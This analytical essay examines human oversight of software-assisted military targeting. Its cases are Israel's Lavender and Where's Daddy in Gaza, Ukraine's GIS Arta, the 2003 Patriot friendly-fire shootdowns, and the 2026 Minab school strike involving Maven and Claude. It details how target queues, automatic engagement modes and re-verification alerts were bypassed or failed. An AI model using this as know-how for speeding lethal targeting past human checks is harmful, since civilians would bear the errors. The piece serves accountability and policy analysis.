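The former officer did not explain how the military chose which half to hit, or what happened to the others. Some of the 400 may have been candidates still awaiting approval, in which case legal and intelligence checks could account for part of the delay.

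Such days may have been unusual early in the war. The strike totals that +972 Magazine collected, mostly from the military, give these daily averages:

| Operation in Gaza | Targets struck | Days | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| From October 2023 | 15,000 | first 35 | 429 |

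If 400 new targets in a day was exceptional, then in those first 35 days the air force was striking targets faster than analysts were finding them. Kingsley likewise reports that eleven officers and officials said the air force used up much of its pre-war target bank within days, and that five officers said many colleagues were encouraged to propose a set number of new targets each day. B. remembered superiors shouting for more targets. Colonel S's remark may date from before the war, since +972 reported in November 2023 that the official in charge of the target bank had told The Jerusalem Post much the same thing earlier that year.

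The supply of targets probably differed by type. The military could run out of well-researched rocket stores while it still had a long list of junior suspects. One of +972's sources said that if officers called off a strike on a junior suspect, they moved straight to the next, with "another 36,000 waiting". Approving each person separately did not control the score needed for an attack, which determined who was in danger when targets were scarce, or the order of attack, which determined it when they were plentiful.

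Officers entered people into Where's Daddy and waited for alerts that they had come home, so the order of attack for junior suspects depended partly on who came home first. One officer told +972 that he had added about 1,200 people on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen, and that he later thought this had been a serious decision to make at his level. Of the three programs, Where's Daddy is the closest to the scheduling part of an allocation tool, because its alerts helped set the hour of the attack, which tended to be when the suspect's family was also at home.

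Information about a target gets older while a strike waits in a queue. Eight officers told the Times that hours often passed between the assessment of civilian risk and the strike. In mid-November 2023, the air force targeted a money changer linked to Islamic Jihad, a militant group allied with Hamas, seven hours after intelligence officers had last checked where he was and who was with him. He had already left, and the strike killed two women. The air force was supposed to recheck its estimates of civilians but did not always do so. An allocation tool that schedules a whole night of strikes at once would create similar gaps unless someone checks each site again before the attack.

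### Kropyva and GIS Arta in Ukraine

Ukraine is a more direct comparison because its forces use software that passes targets to weapons. Volunteers developed Kropyva after Russia first invaded in 2014. It runs on tablets, shows positions on a digital map, lets units exchange coordinates and calculates how an artillery crew should aim. GIS Arta collects target reports from drones and observers, identifies which guns or mortars are well placed to fire, and sends them the mission. Journalists have compared it to a taxi app that finds a nearby driver. Press reports in 2022 said that GIS Arta had cut the time from sighting a target to firing from about 20 minutes to one, but the reports relied largely on Ukrainian accounts.

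Aiming a gun is a matter of physics, and neither that nor matching targets to guns requires machine learning, though some articles list both programs as military AI. Ukrainian forces use machine learning for other tasks, such as recognising vehicles in drone footage, and the results can reach the artillery as target reports. Someone who reviews a fire mission may therefore depend on AI even if the program that assigns the gun uses none.

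GIS Arta does roughly the same job as Israel's Fire Weaver, and its speed leaves little time to question the choice of gun. But a drone operator can often still see the target when the first shell lands, correct the aim and stop the firing if civilians appear. In the Gaza cases, officers often relied on phone data that were hours old. A decision made in one minute with a live view of the target can therefore be better informed than one made after an hour reviewing old data.

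As with Fire Weaver, the person watching the target may never consider whether a different weapon would be safer for people nearby. During Ukraine's shell shortage of early 2024, crews could see many more targets than they had shells for, so somebody had to rank them. No public record shows how often Ukrainian officers changed the software's choice of gun or order of targets, so the comparison is based on how the systems work, not on how well people reviewed their choices.

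### How far the testimony can be trusted

Nearly all the Israeli officers who criticised the system spoke anonymously, so outsiders cannot check what they were able to see. The Times interviewed far more people than +972 did, and its reporting supports several of +972's main claims, including the limit of 20 civilians, the use of unguided bombs and some units' reliance on Lavender alone. The 20-second checks, the 90% sample and the figure of 37,000 come mainly from +972's sources.

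Those sources also disagree about timing. One said the mass bombing of junior suspects lasted only a week or two and then stopped, mainly to save bombs. Others said the army began to adopt Lavender's list automatically about two weeks into the war. If both are right, the mass bombing and the automatic adoption of the list overlapped only briefly. The sources may also have served in different units and each described what happened in their own.

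Officials have their own interests, and they tend to emphasise the software when they describe success and the human analyst when they answer accusations. The former senior officer told The Jerusalem Post that 80% of Israeli strikes during the 2024 ground war in Lebanon were AI-driven, and that at least 5,000 more soldiers would have died without the technology. He didn't explain how he calculated either number. The military told the AP that its tools had often minimised civilian casualties, also without published figures.

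Nobody outside the Israeli military has seen its logs of who approved what. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations, but this doesn't show how carefully people checked the results. The military may not know how accurate its methods were. Eleven officers involved in target selection told the Times that it rarely tried to count the civilians killed, even when it reviewed a strike afterwards. RUSI likewise found no indication of a process for correcting Lavender while it was in use. Even complete logs would therefore leave out many of the mistakes.

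Researchers also cannot observe the same war without the software. The Israeli air force struck about four times as many targets per day in late 2023 as it did in 2014, when the military did not yet have Gospel, but its aims and its limits on civilian deaths had also changed. Two days after the Hamas attack, the military's spokesperson said the emphasis was "on damage and not on accuracy". Commanders with that emphasis might have bombed just as heavily from a cruder target list.

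B. thought that people would have done worse. He trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and said that the machine "did it coldly". He may be right about individual judgements, but a grieving officer working by hand could not have researched tens of thousands of suspects. The system could therefore have led to more mistaken attacks in total, even with a lower error rate. For example, 1,000 strikes with a 20% error rate would include 200 mistakes, while 10,000 strikes with a 10% error rate would include 1,000.

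The military could learn more by comparing its own units. During the same weeks and under the same limits on civilian deaths, some units listened to a suspect's calls before approving him as a target, while others accepted the listing in Lavender. Investigators could take a random sample of targets from each group and establish who the people were. The difference in error rates would be a reasonable estimate of the effect of listening to the calls, provided the units had been looking for similar suspects.

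## Accident investigations from the Patriot shootdowns to the Minab school strike

Accident investigators usually have better evidence than the reporters who covered Gaza. After an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet in March 2003, the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses. Patriot is an air-defence system, not an allocation tool, but people had a chance to stop both that shot and a second that destroyed a US Navy F/A-18. The most relevant case for planning software is the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, but the Pentagon had not published its findings by mid-July.

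### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, two Tornados were returning from Iraq to an air base in Kuwait. As the second began its descent, the Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them and had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They checked the track with IFF ("identification friend or foe"), which sends a coded signal and waits for an automatic reply. They got no reply and fired in self-defence, killing both men in the Tornado.

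The crew had followed their rules of engagement, and the computer had applied the criteria in its program. Those criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide and were so broad that a descending jet could meet them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The crew's IFF check largely repeated a test the computer had already run, because the computer counted a missing reply as a sign of a hostile missile. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. A reply in the encrypted mode would have prevented the engagement. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted mode, but the battery did not have the codes for it. Even with the codes, that mode might not have helped if the Tornado's whole IFF unit had lost power.

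The crew had limited access to better information outside the battery because their communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and they could reach battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. The board thought that a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. It listed "autonomous" operation as a contributory factor, meaning that the battery was isolated, not that it fired without people.

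Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado too, because the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But a crew that waits when the missile is real may itself be killed, and the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training concentrated on generic threats and did not teach crews to recognise false alarms. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament there was no single cause.

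### The F/A-18

In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the system since the late 1970s and later led the laboratory's study of the shootdowns. He explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that after the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a "second look" before any more shots. They left the system in automatic mode but had batteries put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready.

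Radar interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The battalion's tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only wanted to prepare for a shot, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a missile that did not exist, found the F/A-18 and destroyed it.

Hawley notes that decisions about ballistic missiles must often be made too quickly for a higher headquarters to authorise each shot, though he does not say how much time was available. The director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand because it thought the director had enough evidence to end the engagement after the launch. Hawley considered this hindsight bias because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The board also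 criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking.

Human approval failed in different ways in the Tornado and F/A-18 shootdowns. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado decided to fire, but almost everything they could see supported the wrong decision. In the F/A-18 case, a human order released the missile, although the person who gave it had not decided to fire. People who approve plans in software can also give an order they don't intend. If the software sends plans straight to pilots, it must prevent an officer who means to save a draft from sending it by accident.

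Hawley had warned the Army about these problems in an unpublished 1992 paper. He later concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is a "de facto fully automated system", and that developers and users often treated "positive human control" as little more than having someone at the console. After 2003 the Army added oversight of engagement decisions and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. But it did not lengthen training much, and similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

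### Maven in the war with Iran

Project Maven began in 2017 as software for finding objects in drone footage. By the time the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the Maven Smart System could also help plan the strikes. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, cited by Klare, said its courses of action included directions of attack and munitions. Maven therefore pairs weapons with targets, as an allocation tool does. In late 2024 the military added Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Users of the combined system can generate lists of targets, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, the system can review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

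Klare writes that the White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Neither figure shows how many of the suggested targets American forces struck.

Central Command already had a database of thousands of possible targets. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials and people familiar with the campaign, who said the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, not fixed ones it already knew about. They said Claude had a more modest role, scanning and summarising documents. If they are right, Maven may have contributed more on the first day by ranking known targets and planning strikes on them than by finding new ones. The Pentagon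 has not published figures that would settle this.

Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee in May that Maven and a related data platform had "enabled" strikes on more than 13,000 targets. He said they had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and later that they had cut the time to synchronise targeting from weeks to hours. These may be different tasks, but he defines neither. He gives no figures for how often people rejected a target or changed a weapon, and does not mention the Minab school. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* found that even senior members of Congress responsible for defence did not know how the military was using AI in the strikes on Iran.

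### The strike on the school

A Tomahawk cruise missile hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab on the first day of the war. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites UN and Iranian officials who said at least 168 people died, more than 100 of them under 12. Iranian state media later gave a toll of 168 children and 14 adults, while The Decoder cites an estimate of 120 children.

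The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The building was inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images. A Washington Post analysis, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016 and that a play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. Anyone comparing old and new images could have seen the changes about nine years before the strike.

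The evidence that an American missile hit the school is strong, though the administration had not directly accepted blame by July. President Trump said on 7 March that Iran was responsible, but gave no evidence. The next day, ProPublica reports, the research group Bellingcat said it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk striking next to the school. Iranian state media later showed Tomahawk fragments from the site, and the United States is the only party to the war known to have these missiles. A US official told NPR that a preliminary American assessment had found the United States at fault (Michigan Public, 2026).

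The reasons are less certain. Most of what is publicly known about them comes from anonymous officials, and their accounts fall into three groups.

Outdated intelligence is the explanation with the most support. Klare writes that, according to Central Command's preliminary assessment, American intelligence maps did not show that the building had become a school. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, an analyst flagged the changes in 2019, but the systems holding the information were not connected and the note went unseen. If that report is accurate, the military had the right information for almost seven years but did not get it to the people choosing targets.

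**Ignored warnings** would be a more direct failure. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development software had repeatedly displayed alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that people had ignored them for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that the sources thought this had directly contributed to the strike. This account depends on one outlet's anonymous sources and does not establish who saw the alerts or how many other targets had them.

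Over-reliance on AI is the most disputed explanation for the Minab school strike. Klare writes that the school had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but also cites officials who told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources blame the people who compiled target lists before the war, and say the compound had probably been on a list for years.

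Klare says it is unclear whether AI played any role in the strike. Claude might have summarised a file on the site, or it might have had nothing to do with the strike. Albergotti writes that neither the military nor Palantir has indicated that it wants to remove people from the process altogether, but a person can make the final decision from a list or ranking that software produced.

Human error and software may also have both contributed to the strike. An analyst could have recorded the building as a naval facility years ago, and Maven could have copied that record into a list, ranked the site for the first day and proposed a Tomahawk. In that case, people would have made the original mistake, and the software would have helped determine when and how the military acted on it. No public evidence shows that this happened, but an inquiry that examined only whether AI had misidentified the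 school would miss this kind of influence.

Official explanations can also change. *Machine Failing* (2024), whose cases include the Patriot shootdowns, describes how the US Navy first blamed the crew of the destroyer USS John McCain for a fatal collision in 2017. Later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software.

Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made the mistake at Minab, because it could have compared the satellite images or searched the internet. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Software could have helped, but only if someone had set it to recheck fixed targets that people had already approved. Pentagon data from 2024, cited by Air Force Times, seem to support the opposite view. Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, and less than 30% in conditions such as bad weather, while human analysts identified 84%. But those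 figures are old, and they measure how well the software recognised objects in images, not whether it would notice that a building recorded as a naval facility had become a school.

### Did anyone recheck the building?

American practice included at least one chance to catch the mistake after target approval. According to Albergotti's sources, human reviewers would normally recheck that targets were legitimate in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they saw anything odd, they would request a software comparison of new and old satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone requested one for Minab.

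Either nobody carried out the review or the review missed the school, which it could easily have done. Under the procedure Albergotti describes, reviewers get an older picture for comparison only if something already looks wrong, so they were least likely to catch a record that was wrong but plausible. A building beside a naval base, in a file labelled "naval facility", gives a reviewer little reason to ask for the older picture, and the new wall and entrance stand out only next to it.

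If CNN's sources are right about the alerts, the usual concern about automation bias covers only part of the problem. People may have trusted an outdated database record, but they also overrode the software's alerts to check it. Requiring another signature would not necessarily have helped, because the next person could have dismissed the same alert. Software that blocked the scheduling of any target with an overdue check would have been harder to ignore.

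The crew that launched the Tomahawk could not be expected to catch the error, because they fired it from a ship or submarine far out of sight of the playground. Any useful check had to happen before they received the target.

### Did reviewers have enough time?

Critics often cite the number of targets as evidence that human review was empty. Oliverio reports that witnesses at a hearing in Washington on 16 September told Congress that human approval may not be enough. The arithmetic for 1,000 targets does not show that review was impossible:

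| Time spent on each target | Total reviewer-hours | Posts staffed around the clock for one day | People working one eight-hour shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 167 | 7 | 21 |
| 1 hour | 1,000 | 42 | 125 |

At ten minutes per target, 14 people in two shifts of seven could review the whole list in a day. Three separate ten-minute checks of each target would take 500 hours, or 21 posts staffed around the clock. This is a lot of work, but a headquarters running a major war could plausibly find the staff. The average over the first 38 days was lower, at about 342 targets a day, which would take 57 reviewer-hours a day at ten minutes each.

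Reviewers had more than the first 24 hours to do their work, because the United States had prepared many of the targets long before the war. Albergotti's sources think the compound in Minab was one of them, in which case its file could have been open to review for months.

The same calculation does not show that reviewers used the time well. In ten minutes they could have searched for the site online or compared two satellite images, but rereading a file that listed the site as a naval facility would not have helped, even for an hour.

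Acting on the alerts might also have been feasible. If 300 of the 1,000 targets had overdue checks and each new check took an hour, thirteen posts staffed around the clock could have finished them in a day. Alternatively, the commander could have postponed those targets until they had been checked. The real number of alerts is unknown. If nearly every target had one, reviewers may have learned to ignore them, and the military would have needed either far more analysts or a shorter list.

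### Causes and error rates

An inquiry into one accident can trace how a mistake passed each check, and sometimes identify a change that would have prevented it. The British board concluded that a working encrypted IFF reply would have saved the Tornado, and that a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped. It listed eight contributory factors but did not try to calculate how much each mattered. Several may have been necessary for the accident to happen, so dividing the blame into percentages would make little sense.

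The cases are much less useful for estimating how often such mistakes happen. By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's 11 engagements (18%) in the 2003 war hit friendly aircraft. With so few engagements, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 52%. Even a precise rate would cover only the occasions when Patriot fired, leaving out the friendly aircraft it tracked but did not fire at.

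The Minab school is 0.1% of 1,000 targets and less than 0.01% of 13,000. Neither figure is an error rate, because the total number of mistaken targets is unknown. The deaths of so many children led journalists and the Pentagon to investigate this strike, but a missile that hit an empty office by mistake might attract no attention. News organisations did report damage to other civilian facilities in Iran.

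Successful checks are just as hard to count. If a reviewer found a school on the list in January and removed it, there would be no strike and probably no news story. Investigators therefore cannot tell from the Minab case whether reviewers catch most mistakes or almost none, or whether a planning staff without Maven would have made more. To estimate that, they would need to examine a random sample of targets, including ones reviewers removed before a strike.

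### The unpublished inquiry and the response in Congress

The formal investigation began in March. NPR's source expected it to include interviews with everyone involved, from planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike. Egypt Independent reports that investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. An official attributed the delay since then to failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military had also delayed a related review of its intelligence.

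In early July, an Associated Press reconstruction carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that there was still no final account of what had happened, although the military had evidence almost immediately that a missile had struck the site of the school. On 13 July, about four and a half months after the strike, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its investigation (Stewart and Ali, 2026).

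The September hearing appears to have been organised by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* lists witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, but none from the Pentagon or Palantir. The hearing was therefore better suited to debating rules for military AI than to establishing who had checked the building in Minab.

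Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, argues that armed forces should redesign human oversight because they cannot keep its current form at machine speed. Under this proposal, governments would agree in advance which judgements must remain human, and would use AI to improve oversight. Summers points to British practice, in which a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise. In a case like the Minab strike, both advisers would still need to know that the building was a school.

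A bipartisan bill from July 2026 would require human oversight of intentionally lethal uses of AI-enabled weapons, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). For the first five years, commanders would also have to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI. The bill exempts missile defence, so it would probably not cover a system like Patriot.

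The rule on "AI-generated" targets might not have prevented the Minab strike either. If people had put the compound on a list years earlier and Maven had only raised its priority, lawyers could argue that the rule did not cover it. Even if the rule applied, an officer might have verified the target against the same outdated map. Axios does not mention any requirement to check the software's choice of weapon, time or priority.
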